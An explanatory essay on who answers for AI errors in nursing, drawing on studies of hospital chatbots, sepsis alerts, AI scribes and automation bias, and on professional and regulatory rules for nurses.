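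Wan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Outpatient reception via collaboration between nurses and a large language model*, tested this kind of filter in Shenzhen. They built a chatbot from recorded conversations at hospital reception desks, randomly assigned 2,185 patients either to the chatbot with a nurse on hand or to a nurse alone, and analysed 2,164 of them. Patients using the chatbot asked questions aloud, such as where a department was or which specialist to see for a cough, and it answered aloud. A nurse reviewed an answer only if the system flagged it, and could then change it.

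The arrangement did well on most measures. Satisfaction averaged 3.91 out of 5 with the chatbot and 3.39 with nurses alone. Patients and staff had to revisit the same question in 3.2 percent of chatbot cases, compared with 14.4 percent of the others. Raters who did not know which group an answer came from scored both groups' answers about equally for safety. However, the trial admitted only people aged 20 to 60, which leaves out many of the patients who use hospitals most.

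The alerts were 99.3 percent accurate, but a system that never raised an alert would have been 96.3 percent accurate, because evaluators later found 40 uncertain or potentially harmful answers among the 1,080 patients in the chatbot group. The share of those 40 that the system flagged is a more useful measure. It flagged 34, or 85 percent, though with so few cases the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 94 percent. The published rates imply about two false alarms as well, so nurses looked at roughly 36 of the 1,080 answers, a tiny workload for catching most of the problems.

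Six problem answers went to patients without any nurse seeing them. Wan and colleagues list recurring phrases that signal uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure" or the chatbot's statement that it is only a language model. An answer can be wrong and dangerous without any such phrase. In one example from their collection of low-scoring answers, which pairs chatbot and nurse replies to the same questions, a parent reported that a coughing child had suddenly begun to struggle for breath. The nurse sent them straight to the emergency department and promised to warn the staff there. The chatbot directed them to the paediatric department on the third floor and mentioned the emergency department only at the end. Its answer contains none of the listed phrases, and evaluators gave it 1 out of 5 for safety.

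When another patient wanted a vaccination, the chatbot replied that it was an AI language model and could not provide one. A trigger based on the listed phrases would have caught that answer, although the answer risked little more than confusing the patient.

Nobody can fairly ask the nurse to explain an answer that the system never showed her. That question should go to the people who decided what should count as uncertainty and accepted that some bad answers would get through. A nurse working alone also gives some bad answers, and the safety ratings suggest that the chatbot was no worse overall, but people can ask her what she was thinking.

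The researchers found the six misses only by reviewing the conversations afterwards. A hospital that bought the same system and never audited the unflagged answers would see only the 36 flagged ones. Because 34 of those were real problems, it could easily conclude that the filter worked almost perfectly.

### How a sepsis score became an order

Adam Hart has been a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, for 14 years. Scientific American reports that a few years ago, while he was helping in the emergency department, an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's system flagged sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that needs early treatment. The charge nurse, who runs the shift, told Hart to take the woman to a room at once, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids.

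Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the patient's collarbone, a sign that her kidneys were not working properly, and warned that so much fluid might build up in her lungs. The charge nurse pointed to the alert and repeated the instruction, but Hart refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

Sepsis software usually leads to treatment in four steps:

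1. The software turns data in the patient's record into a risk score.
2. If the score passes a threshold, it becomes a flag, and the nurse may no longer see whether the case was borderline.
3. The hospital's protocol ties the flag to a set of actions, including fluids.
4. A senior nurse turns the protocol into an instruction to one nurse about one patient.

In Hart's account, nobody had to consider the woman's kidneys before he looked at her. The sepsis flag may well have been right, though Scientific American does not report whether she had sepsis. Hart objected to the treatment, so a more accurate program would not have helped and might even have made the charge nurse more insistent. A rule in the protocol to withhold fluids from dialysis patients until a doctor has seen them probably would have helped.

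Hart could override the alert, but he could not change the protocol or order a different treatment. His refusal worked partly because a doctor was within earshot. If he had given the fluids and the woman's lungs had filled, the record would probably have shown a sepsis alert, a prompt response and his name beside the fluids. If his refusal had been wrong, it would have shown that he withheld treatment for sepsis.

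The story rests on Hart's account. The hospital would not comment on the case, but its spokesperson said that AI supports its staff's judgement and does not replace it. A nurse who refused a protocol and turned out to be wrong would be less likely to tell a magazine, so one case cannot show how often refusing is the better choice. Hospitals write sepsis protocols because delaying treatment can also kill patients.

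An alert with no protocol attached leaves more to a nurse's judgement, but it may give the nurse little information to go on. In 2023 UC Davis Health tried a chest sensor called BioButton on its bone marrow transplant unit to track heart rate, temperature and breathing. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there, said the alerts flagged changes without specifics and often led to nothing. UC Davis stopped using the sensor after a pilot because it found no clear advantage over its existing monitors. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, estimates that half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. Bedside staff must still check each one, which takes them away from patients they already know are at high risk. Kaiser says it tests and monitors its tools and leaves decisions to the care teams.

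CONCERN, an early warning system that researchers at Columbia University and elsewhere tested in a randomised trial, draws on nurses' own judgement. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, it analyses how often and when nurses assess a patient, because they check more on someone who worries them, and produces an hourly risk score for the whole team. The score supports decisions but does not dictate treatment. It would have been little use to Hart, since nobody had yet assessed the woman often enough to leave a pattern. It could also mislead on a short-staffed night if nurses check everyone less and the scores fall as a result.

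### Co-signing a note that software drafted

An AI scribe records a conversation between a clinician and a patient and drafts the note for the patient's chart. A nurse who checks such a draft was present for the conversation, which gives her a big advantage over the nurse who signs off on Mount Sinai's calls.

*Beyond human ears* (Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang, 2025), a commentary on the research so far, puts the error rate of current AI scribes at about 1 to 3 percent, compared with 7 to 11 percent for automatic dictation. But some studies count only invented facts, while others also count omissions and inconsistencies, so a nurse cannot tell from these percentages how many faulty notes to expect.

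Some errors are easier to catch than others. An AI scribe may document an examination that never took place, which the nurse will recognize if she reads that far. If she signs without noticing, the chart will show the examination under her name, and a colleague may decide not to repeat it. Scribes also attribute a patient's words to the clinician, or the reverse, and misread remarks that depend on context. These errors can look like ordinary findings, which makes them harder to catch. Older dictation software once produced "no vascular flow" where the clinician had said "normal vascular flow", and the patient had an unnecessary procedure.

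Omissions are probably the hardest errors to catch, since nothing on the screen draws attention to them. The scribe works only from sound, so if a nurse sees a patient wince when he sits up but does not mention it aloud, the draft will not include it.

Nurses' own notes also leave out a lot. Topaz and colleagues cite home care research that found that about half the problems nurses and patients discussed, and 21 percent of the interventions, were never recorded. An AI scribe could narrow that gap, or it could bury the important items in a complete account of the visit. Speech recognition also makes more errors with Black patients' speech, so a conscientious nurse would have to spend longer checking the notes from their visits.

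A nurse may not have time to check an AI scribe's notes carefully. Several studies found that scribes cut documentation time by 20 to 30 percent, but another found a saving of only 34 seconds a note, and hospitals may respond to the promised savings by scheduling more patients. If the real saving is near the low end, it leaves little time for careful reading.

Most of the evidence on checking AI drafts concerns doctors. At Stanford, emergency physicians could choose to use a scribe that filled in the history, examination, results and plan within minutes of the conversation. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* describes a separate attestation section, which recorded that the physician had reviewed the draft and told the patient about the tool. This attestation is the same whether the physician rewrote half the note or changed nothing. Keeping the original draft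 with the signed version would let an investigator see what the physician changed. Some products link statements in the note to the transcript, which makes checking quicker.

Nurses' duties in handling these drafts are less settled than some reports suggest. *AI Charting Tools Show Racial Bias and Make Errors*, a news article about the commentary, says that nurses must review, verify and co-sign AI-generated notes and carry full legal responsibility for them. Topaz and colleagues do not make these claims, and they call liability for errors unresolved. The article also mentions a survey in which 29 percent of nurses said that AI-generated notes did not allow editing, but it does not name the survey, so the figure deserves little weight. A nurse who cannot edit a draft she knows is wrong must either sign it, with a correction elsewhere if the system allows one, or delay the chart.

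"Co-signature" is also a misleading word for a nurse's approval of an AI-drafted note, because only the nurse signs it. When a nurse co-signs a student's note, the student has signed it too and can explain what she wrote. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026) accept in *AI Scribes*, an editorial introducing a set of studies on these tools, that clinicians feel less burdened and that the notes are often reasonable, but they regard whether scribes are safe as an urgent question that is still unanswered.

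### When an error gets through

None of the 28 reports that El Arab and colleagues reviewed evaluated what happens after an AI error. None compared ways of assigning accountability or examined how a hospital investigated a mistake, told the patient and put things right. Hospitals may have procedures that researchers have not studied. El Arab and colleagues worry that nurses could remain answerable for output that they lack the information or authority to control.

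They also argue that a required signature proves only that a checkpoint exists. To control the outcome, the reviewer needs enough information, time, competence and independence, and a practical way to stop or correct the system. Hart, for example, had the knowledge to see the danger but not the authority to change the treatment.

Studies rarely measured how much work the checking took. In a trial of a chatbot that interviewed patients before they saw a specialist, consultations took 3.14 minutes instead of 4.41. But patients spent 3.51 minutes with the chatbot, and the specialists also had to read its reports. In a study of patients with balance disorders, an AI system generated questions, and nurses read them out and typed in a standardised version of each answer. No one independently audited those versions, so a wrong diagnosis could have come from the software or from what the nurses typed.

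El Arab and colleagues want hospitals to settle several matters before they switch a system on, including who may change its limits, who may suspend it, who investigates incidents and who tells the patients affected. Knowing who may suspend it matters most to a nurse who signs off calls all day. If she finds the same wrong instruction in three transcripts, she can phone those three patients, but the agent will keep giving the instruction to everyone else on the list unless she knows who can stop it.

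## Why clinical staff miss errors made by automated systems

A nurse can report a wrong instruction only if she notices it, and even careful people often overlook a machine's mistakes. Researchers first described the problem in aviation. In their review of the experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey distinguish two failures. Automation complacency means checking a system less than needed because it is usually right. Automation bias means following a system's advice despite contrary evidence, or failing to act because the system gave no warning.

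Suppose a ward's software gives each patient an hourly score for the risk of sudden collapse. A man gets a high score, and the nurse calls the emergency team even though he is sitting up and eating his lunch. She has made an error of commission by wrongly acting on the software's advice. An error of omission occurs when the nurse fails to act because nothing prompted her, as when a woman's heart rate has been rising since midnight but the software gives her a low score and the nurse leaves her until morning.

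Either failure can lead to an omission. If the nurse never opened the woman's chart, she was complacent. If she opened it, saw the heart rate and let the low score reassure her, she showed automation bias. The hospital's records may look much the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. A lighter workload might have led a complacent nurse to open the chart, but extra time by itself would probably not have helped a nurse who had already looked at it.

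### Why a reliable system gets less checking

Parasuraman and Manzey trace both failures largely to attention. A nurse with six patients cannot watch all of them and the software too. At first she compares every score with the patient. After a few hundred scores that fit, her checks have never changed anything, while call bells and empty drips have needed her every hour, so she attends to those instead. She checks least when the system has been right for longest, so the first serious error is likely to occur when her attention is elsewhere.

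Checking automated work less often is sensible up to a point. Suppose a nurse has ten free minutes. She can read five AI-drafted notes, each with a 1 percent chance of a serious error, or look in on a patient who seemed pale an hour ago and has perhaps a 20 percent chance of being in trouble. Reading the notes gives her only about a 5 percent chance of finding a problem, so she should visit the patient. Complacency means checking less than needed, but the amount needed depends on what else she could do with the time. An investigator who looks only at the unread note will easily judge her too harshly.

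Experience with a system does not stop staff from missing its errors. Parasuraman and Manzey report complacency in experts as well as novices when other tasks compete for their attention, and simple practice did not remove it. Automation bias also affected both groups, and training and instructions did not prevent it. It occurred in teams as well as in people working alone, so a second nurse asked to check the same screen may trust it too.

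### What misleading predictions did to nurses' judgement

The experiment closest to ward nursing comes from Ohio State University. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods published it in the journal *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025 and described it for a wider audience in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). They asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to review ten past intensive care cases each and rate how concerned they were about the patient. A good rating was high for a patient heading for an emergency and low for one who was not. Participants always saw the patient's vital signs and lab results, and they worked under four conditions:

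1. no help from AI;
2. an AI prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care;
3. AI annotations that highlighted the relevant data;
4. the prediction and the annotations together.

When the AI's predictions were most accurate, participants did 53 to 67 percent better than they did without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96 to 120 percent worse. The baseline is how well participants told emergencies from non-emergencies unaided, and performance can fall more than 100 percent below it. Suppose that without AI they gave emergency patients an average concern rating of 7 and the others 3, a gap of four points. A 100 percent decline would close the gap, so the ratings would no longer help anyone decide whom to see first. A 120 percent decline would reverse the gap, and nurses would worry slightly more about the stable patients.

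Adding annotations to AI predictions was supposed to help nurses catch bad ones, but it made no significant difference. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo says the prediction, a solid red bar on the screen, "swept everything else away". Annotations alone had similar but weaker effects than the prediction.

Some of the cases in which the AI misled people most were ones that nurses handled easily without it. The software and the nurses had different weaknesses and could have made up for each other's errors, but a misleading prediction took away the nurses' advantage on routine cases. Morey and colleagues think that participants did not reliably recognise when the software was wrong, rather than slacking off or consciously leaving the decision to it.

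Most participants in the experiment were undergraduates, and the 12 licensed nurses were too few to show how experienced staff would do. Everyone judged from a screen, whereas a nurse at the bedside might have noticed that a patient with a low score was grey and sweating. The lack of these visual signs matters most in remote monitoring, where the person who checks the alerts often cannot see the patient either.

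The software could still be useful on average. Suppose a tool is at its best for 95 patients in 100 and at its worst for the other five. Using the midpoints of the two ranges, nurses would do 60 percent better with it for the 95 and 108 percent worse for the five, an average gain of about 52 percent. A hospital that looked only at the average would buy the tool, perhaps rightly, but it would also need a plan for the five patients whom nurses would assess less accurately with the tool than without it.

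### Experienced readers miss less but still miss a lot

Much of the evidence on experience comes from doctors who read images. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made up the ratings. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

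Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For moderately experienced readers the figures were 81.3 and 24.8 percent, and for very experienced ones 82.3 and 45.5 percent. Experience helped a good deal, but even the very experienced readers gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Sánchez points out that nothing depended on the answers, and that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make. Rarer errors would harm fewer patients, but each might be harder to catch because nobody would be expecting it.

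A smaller experiment also suggests that clinical training protects against automation bias. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast imaging decisions with 20 trainee radiologists, more advanced training cut the odds of automation bias to about a tenth. The sample is too small to establish the size of the effect, but its direction matches Dratsch's result. A hospital that gives checking to junior staff because it uses AI may be taking the task away from the people who do it best.

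Automated systems can mislead staff by failing to raise an alert as well as by making a wrong suggestion. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 percent unaided to 39 percent with the AI. The absence of a mark seems to have reassured them. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

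Clinical staff may over-rely on advice from people as well as from machines. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI. Part of the problem may be that people tend to take advice when they are unsure. But a colleague who gave bad advice, unlike an AI system, can explain it afterwards and take a share of the blame.

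### Trials with language models

Language models write fluently and sound confident, which might make their errors harder to doubt, though Sánchez notes that the studies did not test this directly. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial of 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI and could choose whether to consult the model. They worked through six written cases, and for one group the researchers planted serious errors in the model's advice on three of them. That group reasoned less accurately than the doctors who received the unaltered advice. The training did not prevent this effect. It may have reduced it, but the trial included no untrained doctors for comparison.

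Two other simulations suggest the same. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a sign of over-reliance when doctors received AI suggestions while still gathering information from the patient. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals whose accuracy fell below their unaided level when the AI was wrong. Correct AI advice made a correct decision far more likely.

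Doctors can also reject good advice. Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors complex written cases. Those who could use the language model GPT-4 scored a median of 76 percent, against 74 percent for those who could not, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The researchers suggested, but did not test, that doctors may have stuck to their first impressions and dismissed correct suggestions. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but doctors would still have to work out which of its answers to accept.

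AI improves detection in some settings, and the best evidence of this benefit is stronger than the evidence of harm. A Swedish trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and their reading workload was 44 percent lower. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI. In a colonoscopy trial, doctors found precancerous growths in 54.8 percent of patients with AI and 40.4 percent without it.

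Sánchez suggests that these tools work well because they point to a spot the doctor can inspect at once. A diagnosis from a language model is much harder to check, since the doctor has to redo most of the reasoning. This remains a hypothesis, though the review of medical education also reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify. If it holds in nursing, a drafted note about a wound the nurse can look at would be safer than a summary of a phone call she never heard.

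### When nurses stop listening to alerts

Software that is often wrong creates a different problem, alert fatigue, in which staff begin to dismiss warnings by reflex. In *Deciding with the machine*, an editorial on nursing, Limongi (2026) imagines a nurse who, after weeks of false alarms, dismisses her third sepsis alert of the night because the patient looks stable. Limongi also imagines a newly qualified nurse who delays reporting that a patient is getting worse because the system has not flagged anything. Limongi sees both failures as part of the same problem, that people with limited attention have to work with a badly designed system.

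Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the health records company Epic, before anyone independent had evaluated it. According to Sánchez, an outside test on 38,455 hospital stays found that the model caught 33 percent of sepsis cases and that 12 percent of its alerts were for patients who had sepsis. Given its false alarm rate of 17 percent, those figures imply that about 66 of every 1,000 stays involved sepsis. The model flagged about 22 of those cases, missed 44, and raised about 159 false alarms.

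A nurse who dismissed every one of those alerts would have been right seven times out of eight. The absence of an alert was little reassurance either, since about 5 percent of patients without one had sepsis, compared with 7 percent of all patients. A nurse could not have worked out on the ward how little information the model provided, because she saw the alerts one patient at a time and rarely learned about the cases it had missed, but someone with access to the hospital's data could have.

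Clej, Fizedean and colleagues (2026), in *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, surveyed 239 nurses at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, where the records system had started to show risk scores, reorder task lists and suggest text. They classed 26.8 percent of the nurses (64 people) as over-trusting, 41.0 percent (98) as balanced and 32.2 percent (77) as resistant. Alert fatigue was the factor most closely linked to an intention to override alerts. Moral distress, the strain of knowing the right thing to do and feeling unable to do it, accounted for part of the link.

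The resistant nurses also felt least able to speak up in their teams. Clej and colleagues suggest that people who do not feel safe objecting may override alerts by reflex or in secret. Adam Hart, who refused to give fluids after a sepsis alert in Nevada, objected aloud, and a doctor heard him. If a nurse quietly dismisses an alert instead, no doctor hears the objection and no one receives a complaint that might lead them to fix the software.

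These percentages should be read with caution because the survey asked nurses what they intended to do, and the researchers had no logs of what they did. In one sample question, a risk score flags a stable patient as high-risk, and the nurse says how likely she is to dismiss the alert. Dismissing it might be the right decision, so a high score does not mean bad judgement. The statistical profiles were based on fatigue, distress, mental load, resilience, sleep and the sense of safety in the team, but they did not include a measure of trust. The label "over-trusting" is therefore partly a guess about how nurses with a certain pattern of strain will behave. Only 47 of the 239 nurses had received any formal introduction to the tools.

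### Skipping the barcode scan

Nurses under pressure also skip checks that a machine would do for them. Many hospitals require a nurse to scan the barcodes on a patient's wristband and on the medicine before giving a dose. A computer compares both with the prescription and sounds an alert if they do not match. This technology contains no AI, and the machine checks the nurse rather than the other way around. But scanning takes time from the nurse's other work, just as reading a drafted note does.

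van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues (2020), in *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, sent observers on medication rounds in four Dutch hospitals between 2014 and 2016. The nurses knew that someone was watching them but not exactly what the observer was recording. In 3,633 of 5,793 administrations, or 62.7 percent, the nurse used at least one workaround, meaning an informal way around the normal procedure. The most common type, 36 percent of the total, was to leave out part of the procedure, for example by not scanning at all. Another 28 percent involved the patient's barcode, often because the patient had no wristband. In 11 percent the problem was the scanning of the medicine, as when a nurse scanned several patients' drugs together or ignored an alert.

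Nurses used workarounds in 45 percent of administrations on shifts with five or fewer patients per nurse, and in 85 percent on shifts with six or more. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, the odds of a workaround were still 5.6 times as high on the busier shifts, with a plausible range of 2.9 to 10.8. Workarounds were also more common on evening rounds than on morning ones. Nurses with more than two years' experience used them no less often than newer colleagues, which suggests that experience helps people recognise an error but does not give them time to look for one.

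The workload figure may partly reflect differences between hospitals. Two of the four hospitals averaged six or more patients per nurse, and each hospital used different software. If the busier hospitals also had scanners that were harder to use, staffing could look more important than it is. Some workarounds were also unavoidable because the patient had no wristband to scan. But the same research team had earlier found that workarounds were associated with medication errors.

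### How many errors get through

The number of errors that get through equals the number of outputs, times the share that are wrong, times the share of wrong ones that the nurse misses. If software drafts 200 notes and 5 percent are wrong, ten notes contain errors. A nurse who catches 80 percent of those notes misses two, and one who catches 40 percent misses six.

The same formula accounts for the six bad answers that the Shenzhen chatbot's filter missed. Of 1,080 answers, 3.7 percent were wrong, and the filter missed 15 percent of those. The number of uncorrected errors would be higher if the nurse failed to correct any of the bad answers the filter sent her.

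A system's accuracy, how much staff check its work, and how much output the hospital asks for all affect one another. Staff check a more accurate system less, and a hospital that saves time may ask for more output.

| Situation | Notes | Share wrong | Share caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful checking | 200 | 5% | 80% | 2 |
| Hurried checking | 200 | 5% | 40% | 6 |
| Better software, so the nurse relaxes | 200 | 2% | 40% | 2.4 |
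| More notes, so she hurries | 300 | 5% | 60% | 6 |

In the third row, the software makes less than half as many mistakes as the worse software, but slightly more of them reach the chart because the nurse checks less carefully. Nobody has measured this exact trade-off on a ward, and a real nurse might relax less than the example assumes. But it shows why a hospital can't judge from a maker's accuracy figure alone whether patients will be safer.

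Checking also takes more time per error found as the software improves. A nurse who spends two minutes on each of 200 notes needs six hours and forty minutes. If 5 percent of the notes contain an error and she catches 80 percent of those errors, she finds eight, or one for every 50 minutes of reading. If only 1 percent contain an error, she finds 1.6 on average, or one for every four hours and ten minutes. A manager could reasonably decide that four hours of nursing time is better spent on something else, but the manager would then be accepting the errors and should answer for that decision. If the hospital still requires her to sign the notes but gives her less time to check them, it makes the same decision without anyone having to take responsibility for it.

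The formula gives all errors equal weight, though a missed allergy can do more harm than a misspelt street name. A nurse with little time might do best to check only the allergies, doses and arrival times in a note. She would catch a smaller share of the errors but protect patients better.

### What training, design and testing achieve

Training in AI has done little to help staff catch these errors in the studies so far, though few have tested it well. Courses teach nurses that the software can be wrong, but experience with patients helps them notice when it has misjudged a particular patient. The students in *Understanding undergraduate nursing students’ learning journeys with artificial intelligence* had learned from practice that an alert can be based on an incorrect record. One saw a low risk score for a patient who looked very unwell and wondered, "should I trust the data or my own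 clinical observation?" Another said that no class had discussed who is responsible when a nurse follows bad advice.

Better displays are the usual technical remedy, but the Ohio State results suggest that adding explanations is not enough. Sánchez points out that most explanations are approximations that another program produces after the prediction, so they may persuade a doctor without showing how the system reached its answer. Limongi proposes that each alert show what triggered it and how uncertain it is, and that nurses be able to record disagreement with one click, because agreeing is easier when disagreement requires a written justification. The one-click button is appealing, and the hospital could use the clicks to find bad alerts. The rest of the proposal is less convincing, since the Ohio State participants saw both a percentage and the relevant data and still followed the misleading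 predictions.

It may work better to make verification quick. Gérard Cachon, a researcher at the Wharton business school, argues in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that anything that makes inspection faster or easier will improve results. Some AI scribes already do this for nurses by providing links to the transcript. Another option is to hide the software's score until the nurse has entered her own judgement. Sánchez describes a similar pattern, in which the clinician forms a view first and treats the software's answer as one more piece of evidence, but presents the idea as untested.

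Hospitals usually learn how accurate the software is, but seldom how accurate their staff are when using it. Ohio State University's *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025) sets out two minimum requirements from Morey and colleagues for their method, Joint Activity Testing. A hospital should test people and software together, and it should include cases where the software does well, badly and somewhere in between. The researchers say every test so far has revealed serious weaknesses in tools that had looked impressive on their own, and that organisations used the results to decide whether to accept, reject or keep developing them. The researchers have some interest in the method's success because they invented it, but they acknowledge that it is slow and expensive. They also warn against fixing only the faults a test finds, because no test finds them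 all.

A cheaper option for a hospital that has already bought a tool would be to slip drafts with known errors into a nurse's review queue, as Dratsch did with mammograms, count how many she catches, and remove the rest before they reach a chart. This would give the hospital her catch rate, the one number in the formula that it usually lacks. Nurses would have to agree to this and trust managers to use the results to adjust workloads, not to discipline individuals.

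Staff may also become worse at catching errors. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, which compared colonoscopies they performed without AI before and after the centres introduced it. The share of patients in whom they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study covered two three-month periods and had no control group, so a change in patients could explain some of the decline. Prasanna Tambe, another Wharton researcher, suggests taking the AI away from time to time to keep people's skills sharp. On a ward, nurses would regularly work shifts in which they assess patients before seeing the scores, or without seeing them. This would use up some of the time the software saves.

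### Whether a nurse should answer for what she misses

If a hospital gives one nurse 200 drafts to check in a shift, it can predict that some errors will get through, though neither the hospital nor the nurse can know which ones. The software's maker largely determines how many drafts are wrong, the hospital determines how many she must read and how quickly, and she only partly controls what share of the errors she catches. Limongi argues that a system is morally lopsided if it holds the professional liable because she "should have verified" but does not give her real conditions for verification.

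One objection to excusing missed errors is that trained professionals are paid to check, and patients rely on their sign-off. If an expected error rate excused every miss, no nurse would ever have to explain one, and careless checking would look the same as bad luck. Skill also makes a difference. In Dratsch's experiment, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to get the rating right despite wrong advice. A nurse who accepts the work without objecting has also accepted some of the risk.

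A nurse who signs a note owes an explanation for its errors, but she is not necessarily to blame for missing them. That depends on how many such errors a competent colleague would catch with the same screen, workload and time. If colleagues would catch nine in ten, she has something to explain, but if they would catch only four in ten, misses are normal under those conditions and the person who set the workload has more to explain than she does. The objection that she should have refused the work assumes that she could, and many nurses cannot do so without leaving patients without care.

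Comparing a nurse with her colleagues also has a weakness, because a whole ward can fall into a bad habit. Most of the Dutch nurses worked around the barcode procedure, but that did not make the workarounds safe. So it also matters whether the nurse overlooked an error or knowingly skipped a step. A nurse who reads a note and misses that an examination in it never happened has tried to check it, while one who leaves a wristband unscanned has decided not to check and should be able to say why. Her reason may be good enough that the hospital has to change the staffing if she had eight patients and her evening round was running late, but probably not if she had three patients and a working scanner.

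## What professional rules, hospital policies and union contracts ask of nurses

Nursing bodies mostly agree that the nurse who made the decision must explain an AI-assisted error. They have been much less definite about what hospitals and technology makers owe nurses in return.

The American Nurses Association (ANA) takes the strictest position on AI, which Stokes (2022) set out in *ANA Position Statement* and ANA republished in 2025. It holds that technology assists a nurse's knowledge and skill but never replaces them, so nurses stay accountable "even in instances of system or technology failure". ANA took those words from the 2015 edition of its code of ethics, which it has since revised. The rule is reasonable if accountability means a duty to explain, since a nurse should be able to describe what she saw and did when an infusion pump fails. But a manager looking for someone to discipline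 could easily take the same words to mean that the failure is her fault.

ANA also expects nurses who use AI to ensure that it is valid and to keep evaluating its reliability. Few bedside nurses could do that, as the case of Epic's sepsis model showed. ANA concedes that it is unrealistic to expect transparency when many health record systems run on trade secrets, and that the average person might not understand the algorithms even if makers disclosed them.

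The American Nurses Association (ANA) asks less of nurse leaders and AI developers than of nurses who use AI. It says leaders who introduce AI must put measures in place to ensure accountability, but it doesn't specify which ones. It also says nurses should press for rules that hold developers "morally accountable". Such rules might make developers accountable later, but nurses already are.

In April 2026 ANA brought together leaders from nursing practice, education, research, regulation, industry and policy for a one-day think tank. *ANA Releases Landmark Consensus Report on Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the participants warned of an "accountability vacuum", because nobody has clearly divided liability between the nurse, the hospital and the developer. They also held that nurses must have the final authority in all care decisions, and that opaque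 systems are incompatible with professional accountability. If a nurse can't understand how a program reached its output, she can't properly answer for relying on it, and a hospital shouldn't ask her to. ANA writes ethical standards for nurses, but it has no power over what hospitals buy.

### What a regulator can require

Regulators, unlike the American Nurses Association, can take away a nurse's licence. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice*, the College of Nurses of Ontario, which regulates nurses in that Canadian province, tells them they are "ultimately responsible" for their decisions about patients. It suggests that nurses ask themselves questions such as whether they could do the task without AI, and whether they may use AI at all if their employer has no policy.

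The College of Nurses of Ontario's documentation standard has been in force since February 2026. The college's *Can Nurses Use Artificial Intelligence Tools to Document Client Care?* explains that nurses are accountable for everything they enter in a patient's record, including text that AI helped to write. They must check that it is accurate and complete and reflects their own assessment. They may use only tools their employer has approved, and they need the patient's informed consent whenever AI records or transcribes any part of an encounter.

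In Alberta, practical nurses, who train for less time than registered nurses, must also know when they are using AI. CLHA, the province's regulator, sets out this duty in its *LPN Practice Guideline* (2025), which also requires them to spot inaccurate output and to tell the employer or the responsible clinician about concerns. Knowing when they are using AI can be hard, because hospitals have had it inside their record systems for years. A risk score on a screen may come from a model that learned from data or from a fixed points scale that experts drew up decades ago, and the two can look identical.

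The Australian College of Nursing, a professional body, took a similar position in 2024. According to CommsRoom's *AI's role in nursing*, the College says nurses must always remain the decision makers and wants regulation and strong governance to support them.

Ontario's nursing regulator has power only over the nurses it licenses, not over software companies or hospital purchasing committees, so its rules unsurprisingly give the duties to nurses. Its approved-tools rule does at least leave the choice of tools to the employer. If a nurse uses an AI scribe that her hospital approved and it records examinations that never happened, the hospital will find it hard to argue that she should never have trusted it.

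### How a nurse could lose her licence over AI

A disciplinary case usually starts when a patient, colleague or employer complains about or reports a nurse. The College of Nurses of Ontario, for example, holds nurses to its standards by acting on such complaints and reports, according to its *Spotlight on Documentation*. Investigators then compare the nurse's conduct with the standards. Depending on the jurisdiction and how serious the lapse is, the nurse may have to take a course, accept conditions on their practice, or stop practising. Unlike a patient who sues for negligence, a regulator generally doesn't have to prove that anyone came to harm.

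That makes some AI cases simple. A nurse in Ontario who signs an AI-drafted note describing a foot examination she never did has breached the documentation standard, even if the patient's feet are fine. A nurse who pastes her observations into a chatbot that her hospital has not approved has also breached it, however good the resulting note is.

A nurse who relied on a misleading risk score is harder to judge, because she did use her judgement but the software made it worse. A board would have to decide what a competent nurse would have done with the same score, and the Ohio State experiment suggests that many would have made the same mistake. She would look careless if the board instead compared her with a nurse who had only the patient's vital signs.

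A nurse can also face discipline from the nursing board or an employer. Adam Hart risked trouble with his employer by refusing to give fluids he believed were dangerous, but if he had given them, he might have had to explain that to the board. The ANA think tank counted this kind of exposure among the risks of unclear liability.

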